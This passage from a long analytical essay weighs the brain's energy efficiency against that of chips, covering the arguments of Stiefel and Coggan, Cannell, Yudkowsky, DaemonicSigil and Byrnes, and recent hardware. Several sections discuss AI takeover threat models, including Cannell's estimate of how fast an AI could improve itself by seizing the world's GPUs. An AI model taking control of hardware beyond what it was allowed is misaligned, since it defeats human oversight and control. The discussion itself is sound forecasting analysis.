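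Sandberg's main objection would hold even if chips had not improved. He argues that the energy needed to emulate a brain may have little to do with the energy needed by an AI that isn't a copy of one. A thinking person passes through a fairly small number of slow, complex mental states, while billions of neurons pass through enormous numbers of fast, simple ones. The neurons use most of the energy. An emulation has to reproduce all of their activity, but another kind of AI could work directly on higher-level representations, such as words, objects and plans, without simulating neurons. The list-sorting example from the first section shows how large the energy saving can be.

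AI designers can also use methods that are awkward or impossible for living tissue. Evolution had to build brains out of cells, in animals that grow from the inside and must stay alive throughout. Engineers train most neural networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. This requires information from distant parts of the network, which a chip can use directly but neurons have no obvious way to get. Sandberg points out that by 2016 a network could learn to recognise objects in a week, which takes a baby many months.

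He argues that energy estimates are too imprecise to rule out dangerous AI, not that AI will be cheap. Until people understand intelligence, he writes, they can't know whether it requires billions of neural firings or only the higher-level steps.

### The premise that present AI contradicts

Stiefel and Coggan knew that an AI need not copy the brain's structure, but argued that it would still have to do the same amount of computation. Training runs can test this claim. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, simulating one second of human brain activity means running at 14.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for eight hours, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Cannell estimated that the whole training of GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. So the computation that taught GPT-3 to write fluent English on almost any subject would not be enough to simulate one second of a person's brain activity, about the time it takes to read four words.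 Simulating that second would use some 21,600 megawatt-hours, enough to train GPT-3 about twenty times.

GPT-3 was much less capable than an educated adult, so this comparison alone doesn't settle the matter. But its successors now complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. They run on groups of chips that draw kilowatts and are shared among many users, so they are doing less computation than the ERASI equation assigns to a brain.

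Whether AI could take over depends on what it can achieve. Stiefel and Coggan, who conclude that a takeover is highly unlikely, would probably reply that efficient AI still isn't really intelligent. They require a machine to reproduce the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation, and they say that clever algorithms are too brittle to do it. This is partly a prediction, which AI has been overtaking, and partly a definition. If intelligence means doing as much computation as a brain does, then an efficient machine can never be intelligent, whatever it achieves. But they define a superintelligence as a system significantly more intelligent than people, which can solve problems people cannot and might be able to control them. Those abilities would make a machine dangerous however few operations it used.

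The comparison with the cart has the same weakness. A cart takes far less effort to pull on rails than through mud, and a better algorithm likewise reduces the energy needed for a task.

The Blue Brain simulation is also an odd choice for measuring how much energy thought requires, because it produced patterns of spikes but did no mental task.

The equation is still useful for organising the question if f comes from a different source. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, a Rubin data centre would need 71 W to match one brain, so f would be about 6.

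| Version (s = 3 throughout) | f | G | Power needed | Compared with US capacity in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, all humanity | 2.7 × 10^13 | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 W | 6.5 trillion times |
| Stiefel and Coggan, one person | 2.7 × 10^13 | 1 | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 810 times |
| Their preprint, 8 million planners | 2.7 × 10^14 | 8 million | 7.8 × 10^22 W | 65 billion times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s on Rubin, all humanity | 6 | 8 billion | 1.7 TW | 1.4 times |
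| 10^15 FLOP/s on Rubin, 8 million planners | 6 | 8 million | 1.7 GW | 0.14% |
| 10^15 FLOP/s on Rubin, one person | 6 | 1 | 210 W | Negligible |

The last three rows are rough estimates. They assume the chips run at peak speed, and each would be a hundred times higher if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s. Even so, a machine that beat one person would need about 21 kW, and one that beat 8 million planners would need 170 GW, about a seventh of US capacity. Only beating all of humanity at once would remain infeasible, at 170 TW. Energy could therefore limit how much superhuman thinking the world can do, but it does not prevent anyone from building a superhuman machine.

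G may also be too high. Multiplying by 8 billion assumes that a machine must match everything every brain does, including steering billions of bodies and learning the same things billions of times. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that a group's output doesn't grow in proportion to its size, but they multiply as if it did.

### The cost of simulating neurons

The claim that simulating a brain in fine biological detail takes enormous amounts of energy does hold up, and newer work supports it. In 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse's whole cortex, again about 10 million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They divided each neuron into hundreds of pieces. The simulation ran only 32 times slower than real time (GeekWire, 2025), compared with 30,000 times slower for Blue Brain.

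Much of that speed came from using a far bigger machine. Fugaku draws roughly 30 MW, so each simulated second took about 10^9 joules, an eighth of the Blue Brain figure. If we scale up by neuron count, as Stiefel and Coggan did, simulating a human brain at normal speed would still need nearly 10 TW, or eight times US generating capacity. The model also left out the brain's ability to rewire itself (plasticity) and the chemicals that adjust how whole regions behave.

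Simulating simpler neurons takes much less power. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that draws about 42 MW according to IT-Online. That is a sixty-fourth of the 2.7 GW figure, ignoring any difference in speed. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough, and the synapses never change, so the simulated brain cannot learn. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a human brain in moderate detail would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, xAI's giant AI data centre.

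## The view that the brain is near the practical limits of computing

Stiefel and Coggan start from the energy a machine needs to copy a brain, whereas Jacob Cannell starts from the least energy any conventional computer could use to do the brain's work. In his 2022 post *Brain efficiency*, he concludes that the brain uses no more than roughly ten times that minimum.

Cannell thinks the brain's distance from these limits matters for forecasts of AI. If the brain uses a million times more energy than it needs to, chips could become a million times more efficient after matching it. He puts that at about two decades of progress under Moore's law, the long trend of fitting more transistors onto a chip, and AI that did the engineering itself might need far less time. If the brain is near the minimum energy use, chips will have little room left to improve once they match it.

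### The energy of a reliable bit

The Landauer limit is about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature. (An electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery.) Cannell does not measure the brain against this figure, because it applies only to an erasure that takes forever or fails half the time. In a working switch, an energy barrier holds the bit in place, and random heat sometimes knocks it over the barrier. The chance of an error falls steeply as the barrier rises:

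error rate = e^(−E/kT)

E is the height of the barrier, and kT is about 0.026 eV at room temperature. In Cannell's examples, the switch is wrong nearly half the time at 0.02 eV, about once in a hundred at 0.1 eV, and once in 10^25 at 1 eV. At the last rate, a graphics chip (GPU) with 10^10 transistors would make about two errors a month. He therefore takes 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy needed for a reliable bit.

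The last error rate is wrong. For 1 eV the formula gives one error in about 6 × 10^16, which means more than a hundred errors a second on the same GPU. Getting down to one in 10^25 takes about 1.5 eV. This mistake doesn't weaken Cannell's case, since needing more energy per bit would put the brain closer to the minimum. A more serious objection comes from DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous physics writer, who argues in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a machine could recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place.

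### Moving bits along wires and axons

Cannell next estimates the energy needed to send a bit along a wire. He treats the wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at 1 eV, and assumes that passing a bit from one tile to the next takes as much energy as one reliable bit operation. That gives about 10^-19 joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules to move a bit one millimetre. With a tenth of the voltage and a lot of error correction, it might fall to 10 femtojoules.

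Real chips fall in this range. Cannell cites an on-chip link that uses 40.4 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and he takes the match as evidence for the model. Other engineering constraints could produce the same figures, though. The organiser of a contest to check Cannell's physics ended up "much more skeptical" of the tiles, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023).

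The brain's wires are its axons (the output fibres) and dendrites (the input branches). Cannell puts their total length at about a million kilometres, or 10^18 nanometres, and supposes that each carries about 10 bits per second:

10 bits per second × 10^18 nm × 10^-19 joules per bit per nm = 1 W

Less reliable signalling would bring this down to about 0.1 W. The length looks reasonable, since AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* estimates that the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, has at least 220,000 km of short-range connections. These would need about 0.2 W at Cannell's minimum energy per unit length. The brain's actual signalling uses more energy than Cannell's minimum, but not hugely more. Levy and Calvert's audit puts it at no more than about 4.8 W across the cortex's grey and white matter.

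A machine could also send its signals as light, which Cannell accepts is far better for long links because it loses much less energy over distance. But light has a wavelength about a thousand times longer than an electron's, so optical parts are too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip. He cites an optical link that uses 5 picojoules per bit, which is less energy than an ordinary wire uses only at distances beyond about 5 cm. He considers superconducting wires even less practical.

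### Multiplying at a synapse

When a spike reaches a synapse, its effect on the receiving neuron depends on the synapse's strength, so the synapse in effect multiplies two numbers. It does this in analog form, representing a number by an amount of electric charge. Charge arrives in separate carriers, such as ions, and their count varies randomly by about the square root of the total. A device using N carriers can therefore distinguish only about √N levels. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, which takes 256² = 65,536 carriers, or roughly 100,000.

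Each charge carrier needs about 0.1 eV, close to the 70 millivolts at which neurons work. One multiplication then takes at least 10^-15 joules. Cannell thinks the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, which would require at least 0.1 to 1 W.

He cites physiology as support, since about as many ions cross the receiving cell's membrane in a typical synaptic event as the calculation predicts. Experimental analog chips mostly use around 10^-14 joules per multiplication, at somewhat lower precision.

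The minimum depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits, because each extra bit of precision requires four times as many carriers. Cannell defends the choice partly by citing AI research, where networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. Measurements of synapses suggest about 5. If every synapse had the 4.7 bits that Olin-Ammentorp uses, the minimum would fall about a hundredfold, to between 1 and 10 milliwatts. Cannell grants that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but argues that the few precise ones account for most of the total. If a tenth of all synapses work at 8 bits, that tenth needs between 0.01 and 0.1 W.

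### How much room is left

| Use of energy | Cannell's inputs | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|
| Moving bits along axons and dendrites | 10^18 nm of wiring, 10 bits per second, 0.1 to 1 eV per bit per nm | 0.1 to 1 W |
| Multiplying at synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 per second, 10^-15 joules each | 0.1 to 1 W |
| Total | | 0.2 to 2 W |

Cannell assumes a 10 W brain, which would use 5 to 50 times the minimum. If we count only the 4.94 W of usable energy that reaches the cortex's grey and white matter, the range is 2.5 to 25 times. Even if the synapses needed almost nothing, the wiring alone would need at least 0.1 W.

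These figures take the brain's layout as given. A brain with shorter wires would have a lower minimum, and Cannell thinks the brain's radius could in principle be about ten times smaller, perhaps a hundred, but argues that heat prevents this. Shrinking the radius tenfold would force the same 10 W out through a hundredth of the surface, which he calculates would raise the brain's temperature to about 1,180 kelvin. He assumes that the brain loses heat only by radiation and that its surface before shrinking is 0.01 square metres, about a fifth of that of a one-litre sphere. Correcting the surface area still gives nearly 800 kelvin, but flowing blood cools a real brain, and a better coolant could carry away more heat.

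The same method suggests that GPUs also have limited room to improve. The transistors in a 2021 GPU used about 100 W for switching that would take 1 W at one electronvolt per switch. Since each transistor also needs about ten segments of wire, Cannell estimates that the real gap is closer to a factor of ten. He cites a forecast by the engineer Ralph Cavin and colleagues that chips at the end of Moore's law would fit 100 times as many transistors in the same area but be only about three times more energy efficient. Running all of those transistors at full speed would take 10 kW, which is unrealistic.

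If a 20 W brain does 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, a Rubin data centre using 4-bit arithmetic is already within about a factor of four of its efficiency. The chip's memory is a much bigger problem than its arithmetic.

### Why the brain is slow

The brain is about a million times slower than a chip, both in how often neurons fire compared with a chip's clock rate and in how fast signals travel. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, while chips run at around a billion cycles per second. Signals travel at about 100 metres per second along the fastest axons and at about half the speed of light along a chip's wires.

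Cannell thinks the brain's slow speed saves energy. If each operation already uses close to the minimum energy, running everything faster takes proportionally more power. A machine with the brain's structure would use about 10 W at a thousand cycles per second, 10 kW at a million and 10 MW at a billion. With a fixed amount of power, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. For example, a system that can move 10^14 bytes per second could go through 10^14 bytes of memory once a second, or 10^5 bytes a billion times a second.

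Cannell argues that a learning system does better with a large memory, because it has to store at least its own history. He estimates that a person lives through about 10^10 moments, each holding around 10^5 bits once compressed, or 10^15 bits in total. The brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses, at 5 bits each, also store 10^15 bits, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. But the match shows only that the brain could hold a nearly complete recording of a person's life, and people plainly remember much less than that. Byrnes estimates that an adult has usefully learned about 100 gigabytes, which is less than a thousandth of 10^15 bits.

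Cannell uses a GPU to show what the other choice costs. A 2021 GPU can do about as many operations per second as a brain, but it has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold the brain's connections. Most of the connection strengths would have to sit in memory chips about 3 cm away. Reading all 10^15 bits once would take:

10^15 bits × 10^-19 joules per bit per nm × 3 × 10^7 nm = 3,000 joules

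Doing this a hundred times per second takes 300 kW, 30,000 times the power of a 10 W brain. The brain avoids this power use by storing each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than connections.

The 300 kW figure is a worst case in which the GPU reads every connection whether or not a spike has arrived. Fetching one byte over the same distance for each of 10^14 synaptic events per second would take about 2.4 kW, which is still 240 times the brain's power.

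Cannell suggests dividing one brain-sized network among about 1,000 GPUs and running 1,000 copies of the mind at once, so that all the copies use each number fetched from memory. The GPUs would together draw around a megawatt, or 1 kW per mind. By 2023 he was using a much lower figure for the brain's memory, about 10 terabytes, which about 35 Rubin chips could hold.

Because neurons are slow, the brain must also think in few steps. A person can recognise an object in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred steps. Cannell infers that learned brain circuits use close to the fewest steps possible. A superintelligence on ordinary chips therefore could not think much faster than an artificial brain running at the same clock speed on the same chips. It could still think much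 faster than a person, and Cannell lists variable speed among the advantages of digital minds.

### From efficiency to a slower takeoff

Cannell concludes from this that human-level AI will become feasible only near the end of Moore's law. He argues that it will resemble the brain, because a machine that has to save energy will store its memory beside its computation. Since hardware will have little room left to improve, he thinks AI will probably not advance far beyond people in days or weeks. He also expects such AI to need something like an education, which would make it much more like an emulated human mind than many people suppose.

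His prediction about timing has not held up well, because AI now proves new theorems on chips that are still improving. Those chips keep memory and computation apart, so the systems are not brain-like in the sense his energy argument requires.

The resemblance Cannell expects between how AI and the brain learn has better support. Networks that train on natural images develop feature detectors like those in the first visual area of the cortex, and he reads this as evolution and engineers arriving at the same good solution. His evidence on learning speed is mixed. He finds image classifiers about level with people and language models far behind. For the board game Go, he understates the practice DeepMind's AlphaZero needed by a factor of 100. He writes that it matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. But the training he describes,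 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, used 400 million positions, not the 4 million he states. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games. AlphaZero's need for far more practice than a person fits his view that AI has more to learn from the brain, but it doesn't show that the brain's method is near the best possible.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell used these arguments against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that if this were true, the brain should not still be more efficient than chips that are approaching the limits of miniaturisation. Whether the brain is more efficient depends on how many FLOPs a chip needs to reproduce one synaptic event, and Cannell's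 estimates of 100 or more would make the brain much more efficient.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) makes the point more precisely. A 10 W brain doing 10^14 synaptic operations per second uses about 600,000 eV for each. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave 0.6 eV, which is less than one reliable bit operation needs and far below the 6,500 eV the post estimates for an analog multiplication.

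In the same post, Cannell uses "efficient" to mean Pareto-efficient. A design is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve one of its qualities without making another worse, as when a heavier car is safer but burns more fuel. He claims that the brain makes about the best available trade-off between size, speed, heat and energy, which is weaker than claiming that nothing could use less energy.

He also estimates how quickly an AI could improve itself by taking over existing hardware. He thought the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could do about 10^26 FLOP per day. He estimates that training a human-level system takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and supposes that each further level of ability takes ten times more. If the human-level system takes 10^26 FLOP, an AI that controlled every GPU would need more than a week to reach the next level. If it takes 10^24, he thinks the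 AI might gain three levels in a week, though the third would take about ten days at 10^26 FLOP per day.

This limit loosens as factories make more chips. One 100-megawatt Rubin data centre can now do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a day in 8-bit arithmetic, over half of what Cannell allowed for the whole world. He expected chips to improve but argued that a sudden leap would still get harder, because people using AI would also become more capable each year.

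### Cannell's own limits on the claim

Cannell's argument covers only conventional computers. Replying to a commenter on DaemonicSigil's post, he agreed that he should be more careful to say "limits for conventional computation". He accepts that reversible computers could one day use far less energy, but he expects them to be large and slow, and to accumulate errors because they cannot erase them as they run. In a summary of his views quoted in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he places the brain "near the pareto frontier for practical 10W computers". A data centre can use far more than 10 W, so an AI could outperform a brain even if its hardware were no more efficient.

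He also limits the claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. He thinks there is quite a strong case that the brain is inefficient at multiplying large numbers. The 2022 essay excludes methods that people learn and invent, such as ways of doing physics or writing programs, because these are still improving quickly through culture.

Cannell believes that the brain's basic learning method is efficient because evolution found similar solutions in separate lineages and AI researchers then rediscovered them. He compares AI to video games, where programmers reached the limits of each new console within a few years. But he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware. His case for a slow takeoff needs both, since a better algorithm would save energy even on chips at the limits of physics.

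## The view that the brain is far from the physical limits

Cannell thinks the brain uses perhaps ten times the minimum energy for its work. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the figure at about half a million times, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) in and out of each stretch of its axon and dendrites before it can fire again. The enzyme that makes ATP may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it. Neurons are younger, and human general intelligence is much younger still, so Yudkowsky expects the brain's "software" to be less than 1% as efficient as it could be.

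Yudkowsky argued that a human-level mind could in principle do less computation than a brain. He also argued that neurons are so slow that the brain has to use vast numbers of them in parallel, even for work that a fast serial machine could do with little computation. A computer that does a thousand steps one after another can imitate a thousand steps that happen at once, but the reverse generally fails, because later steps may need the results of earlier ones.

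Yudkowsky and Cannell argued about the ions in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Yudkowsky pointed out that about 10,000 molecules carry each spike across a synapse, and that the cell then has to collect them again. He could not see how this could come within a factor of a thousand of the best possible efficiency. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it during learning. He estimated that the smallest conceivable digital parts would need around 100,000 operations of at least 1 eV each to do the same. He granted that if a synapse did only a single AND operation, the brain would be using many orders of magnitude more energy than it needed to. Byrnes's view that a neuron's input branches perform simple AND and OR logic is close to that case.

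### Recovering the energy of a bit

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil raised three objections to Cannell's physics. The first concerns Cannell's figure of 1 eV for a reliable bit, which is more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

Both sides accept the limit itself. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports that physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012, by watching a tiny bead flip between two wells made by a laser. A similar pair of wells illustrates the dispute. A particle in the left well represents 0, a particle in the right well represents 1, and the energy barrier between the wells protects the bit. A barrier of 50 kT, or about 1.3 eV at room temperature, is more than enough. The obvious way to erase the bit is to raise the right well until the particle spills over into the left one. This takes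 nearly 50 kT when the particle starts on the right, which is half the time, so the average is about 25 kT.

DaemonicSigil noticed that the wall needs to be high only while the bit is being stored. A more efficient eraser would first raise the particle gradually to the level of the wall, recovering most of the energy this takes, and then push it to one side. In *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil simulated both methods with an error rate of one in 10^15. The obvious method used about 20 kT, while the gradual method used 0.81 kT, or 0.02 eV, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT. The gradual method took about 1,200 times as long as a particle typically needs to jump between neighbouring states, but a computer could make up for the slowness by running many erasers in parallel.

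Cannell replied that every conventional computer loses all of a bit's energy when it erases the bit, and that his limits applied only to those machines. He also objected that the wall is itself made of particles, so moving it reliably should take as much energy as moving a bit. DaemonicSigil answered that the wall moves the same way every time, so its motion creates no information that needs to be erased.

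Michael Frank, a reversible-computing researcher whose work both of them had cited, then joined the discussion. He explained that the passage of his they were discussing described conventional designs, which throw the signal energy away, and that slower methods can in theory get closer to the Landauer limit. But he warned that most analyses leave out the energy used by the control mechanism, which can be substantial. The 1 eV figure is therefore not a fundamental limit, though nobody in the exchange described a working device that gets below it.

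### Multiplying and moving bits

The second objection is to Cannell's figure of about 6,000 eV for an analog 8-bit multiplication at a synapse. DaemonicSigil replied that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits, for which the minimum energy is at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. If the brain needs some randomness in its signals, that should lower the minimum further, because a machine can gain a little energy by absorbing random bits from its surroundings.

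Cannell called this "nonsense" because it ignored reliability and the wiring inside real multipliers. He has a point, since the 0.32 eV covers only the two inputs, while an ordinary multiplier also produces and erases many intermediate results. Only a circuit that computes reversibly inside could reach 0.32 eV, and Cannell had excluded reversible computers.

The third objection is that moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could in principle recover the launch energy when stopping it. Cannell answered that ordinary wires always lose their signal energy, as axons do, and repeated his doubts about light and superconductors. DaemonicSigil thought this replaced a law of physics with a prediction that inventors will never make light or superconductors practical or find another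 alternative.

Byrnes gave a more detailed account of ordinary wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use 500 millivolts for both because that is simplest. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so chips lose:

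(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times more energy in their wires than the noise requires. Closing this gap would take billions of microscopic voltage boosters, one beside each transistor, or switches that work at about a millivolt. Byrnes describes laboratory work on both and thinks a millionfold saving is "very hard but not impossible", but he does not expect commercial chips to use either soon.

The standard formulas Byrnes used predict losses of about the size seen in real chips, provided the chip uses one voltage throughout, so the match Cannell cited for his own model isn't evidence for it over Byrnes's account. Byrnes also rejected Cannell's picture of a wire as a row of tiles that copy a bit from one to the next. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole length, so the bit isn't copied from tile to tile.

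### The prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced the prize in April 2023. He admired Cannell's essay but could not judge its physics, and he promised to reward entries that took the technical argument deeper, whichever side they favoured. At first he found DaemonicSigil's objections unconvincing because they seemed to depend on exotic reversible computers.

The contest drew over a hundred comments. In July, Oldenziel awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and a commenter called spxtr, according to the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Cannell supplied part of the money.

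Following a suggestion by Erdil, spxtr tested Cannell's minimum on a real cable. If 1 W of signal enters 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable, 0.094 W comes out and the other 0.906 W becomes heat. In theory the cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is:

0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second × 100,000 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's lowest figure was 10 femtojoules, about 175 times higher. The example shows that no general law prevents such low losses, but not that chips can achieve them, because a chip has no room for coaxial cables. spxtr attributed the losses in real chips to many separate engineering constraints.

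Oldenziel, who called his own judgement a layman's, concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible and important.

### One calculation with both sets of premises

Suppose the brain does 10^15 eight-bit multiplications per second.

| Premise | Energy per multiplication | Minimum power | A 10–20 W brain uses |
|---|---|---|---|
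| Digital, erasing 16 bits at the Landauer limit | 0.32 eV | 0.00005 W | 200,000 to 400,000 times the minimum |
| Digital, the same 16 bits at 1 eV each | 16 eV | 0.0026 W | 4,000 to 8,000 times the minimum |
| Cannell's analog multiplication | About 6,500 eV | 1 W | 10 to 20 times the minimum |

The first row is close to Yudkowsky's half a million, and the last is close to Cannell's conclusion. The middle row shows that Cannell's requirement of reliable bits explains only a factor of 50 of the difference. Most of the rest comes from counting 8-bit analog precision as necessary.

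Yudkowsky and Cannell may not disagree much about how much energy a synapse uses. Cannell's minimum of 6,500 eV is about 350,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. Yudkowsky sees such a multiple as a sign of waste, while Cannell thinks an accurate analog multiplication requires that much energy.

The three rows leave out the wiring, for which Cannell adds 0.1 to 1 W. If the brain does only 10^14 multiplications per second, each minimum falls tenfold and the brain looks ten times more wasteful on either view.

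### Which minimum matters

The dispute is partly about which machines the minimum should cover. Cannell meant conventional ones, because he was answering a scenario in which an AI running on ordinary graphics chips rewrites its own code and quickly becomes vastly more capable. Reversible computers would not help such an AI, because nobody has practical ones. He also argued that Yudkowsky must have had conventional machines in mind, since axon length would hardly matter for a computer that lost no energy in its wires.

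Cannell thinks a millionfold improvement on the brain is impossible unless every part of the machine is reversible. He compares such an improvement to the progress from the Intel 286 to the RTX 4090, which took about 40 years.

Several commenters thought these limits were irrelevant. One noted that software can improve without better hardware physics. Another argued that an AI only slightly smarter than people could design much better hardware, which would be enough for a takeoff even if software had little room to improve. Cannell's limits apply to this second argument only if the AI must use conventional designs. Yudkowsky first used the claim of a very large gap between the brain and the physical minimum to describe what is possible in principle. In that sense the claim is well supported, though the exact size of the gap depends on how one counts the brain's operations.

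The harder disagreement, which Sandberg's objection also raises, is whether to calculate the minimum energy for the operations the brain performs or for the thinking they produce. One commenter on Cannell's work imagined simulating the gas in a container. Even if the most efficient simulation needed 10^15 FLOP/s, nobody would say that the gas performs that many. The commenter also gave the example of a transistor from the 1980s, which might have needed almost all the energy it used, yet a smaller transistor could do the same job with far less.

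Cannell replied that engineers rate a graphics chip by its FLOP/s even when the program running on it wastes most of those operations. He treats the waste as a software problem, separate from hardware efficiency. This is a reasonable way to rate hardware, but his hardware estimate can't establish how much energy thought requires. For that, he infers that because evolution made neurons efficient, it probably made the brain's learning method efficient too. Yudkowsky argues instead that if evolution left neurons wasteful, it must have left the brain's software, which evolved more recently, even worse.

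Neither inference is strong. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post noted that people differ far more in mental ability than in the energy their brains use, which suggests that the brain's software is not close to optimal. Cannell attributed the differences in ability mostly to combinations of upbringing, experience and variations in the brain. David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the brain's massive energy use is a reason to presume that evolution optimised it heavily. He also said that "we are basically clueless" about how its computation works, so nobody can yet state the problem precisely.

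### How much better ordinary chips can get

Erdil, one of the prize winners, also co-wrote *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which directly estimates the maximum number of 4-bit operations a conventional chip could perform per joule. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all commercial chips. The estimate excludes reversible designs.

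Their calculation adds up three ways of losing energy: switching transistors, charging wires and leakage through transistors that should be off. They assumed that each switch takes between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules (about 0.2 to 6 eV), a range that includes Cannell's 1 eV. They estimated that one 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors on an ideal chip and up to 3,000 on one with more control circuitry. The middle of these ranges gives about 1.9 × 10^16 operations per joule. Including wires and leakage lowers the estimate to 4.7 × 10^15, roughly 200 times better than chips of the time. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

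A Rubin data centre, at 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule, is about 340 times below that limit, although its figure also covers cooling and networking. A chip running at the limit could supply 10^15 FLOP/s on about 0.2 W, a hundredth of the brain's power. Cannell expected much less room for improvement, citing a forecast of a threefold gain by the end of Moore's law.

The estimate supports Cannell better at higher precision. In simple multiplier circuits, the number of parts grows with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation might take four times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that assumption, 10^15 operations per second would need about 0.85 W, almost the same as Cannell's analog figure of 1 W. The gap between the brain and the best conventional chip is at most about 25 times if thinking needs 8-bit synapses, and 50 to 100 times if 4 bits are enough.

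The energy needed to fetch data from memory could cancel much of this gain. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for fetching one bit from a separate memory chip. At that energy per bit, fetching a 4-bit connection strength for each of 10^15 operations per second would take 20 kW, however efficient the arithmetic became.

Manufacturers are still moving chips closer to the physical limits of energy efficiency. In June 2026, IBM announced a chip technology that stacks transistors vertically and fits almost 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that it is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2021 design and could reach the market within about five years. A 70% gain is less than one doubling, and a 200-fold gain would take between seven and eight doublings.

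### Reversible and superconducting machines

Going beyond the CMOS limit would require the kinds of machine that Cannell set aside. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) records Frank's view that engineers can send signals at close to the speed of light with very little loss, and that there is no sign of anything similar in biology. But Wolpert said in the same year that his colleagues in statistical physics regarded reversible computing as a non-starter.

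Engineers have since begun to automate the design of reversible circuits. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a software tool that converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one, choosing the version that uses the least energy at each step. A reversible circuit saves energy by recovering electric charge after use, which it can do only if it also reverses the computation that put the charge there. If the circuit discards a result instead, it loses energy on the scale of a whole transistor switch, far above the Landauer limit. This loss supports Cannell's reply about ordinary chips, though the tool is an attempt to avoid it.

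Reversible circuits need extra wires and extra steps to undo their work. Halving the energy per operation also roughly halves the speed, so keeping the same output would take about twice as many circuits. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), which describes how to replace the gates of an existing chip with reversible ones, also predicts that the chip's area would grow. These trade-offs suit repetitive calculations that keep the hardware constantly busy, as the multiplication of large tables in AI seems to do.

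Superconducting parts are closer to the physical minimum, but they have to stay extremely cold. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy. It works at about 4 kelvin (-269°C), and refrigeration takes away much of its claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips. Even an ideal refrigerator uses about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. If Amir's minimum is the Landauer limit at the bit's own temperature, ideal cooling brings the total to about 0.09 eV, five times the limit at room temperature. That is less than a tenth of Cannell's 1 eV, but real refrigerators use considerably more energy than ideal ones.

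The energy used for cooling cancels any saving from erasing bits at a low temperature, so DaemonicSigil proposed in 2023 that a reversible processor stay cold while a separate part at room temperature did all the erasing. Cannell thinks such machines would suit cold places far from the Sun and does not expect them in the near term.

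## The view that electricity is too cheap to matter

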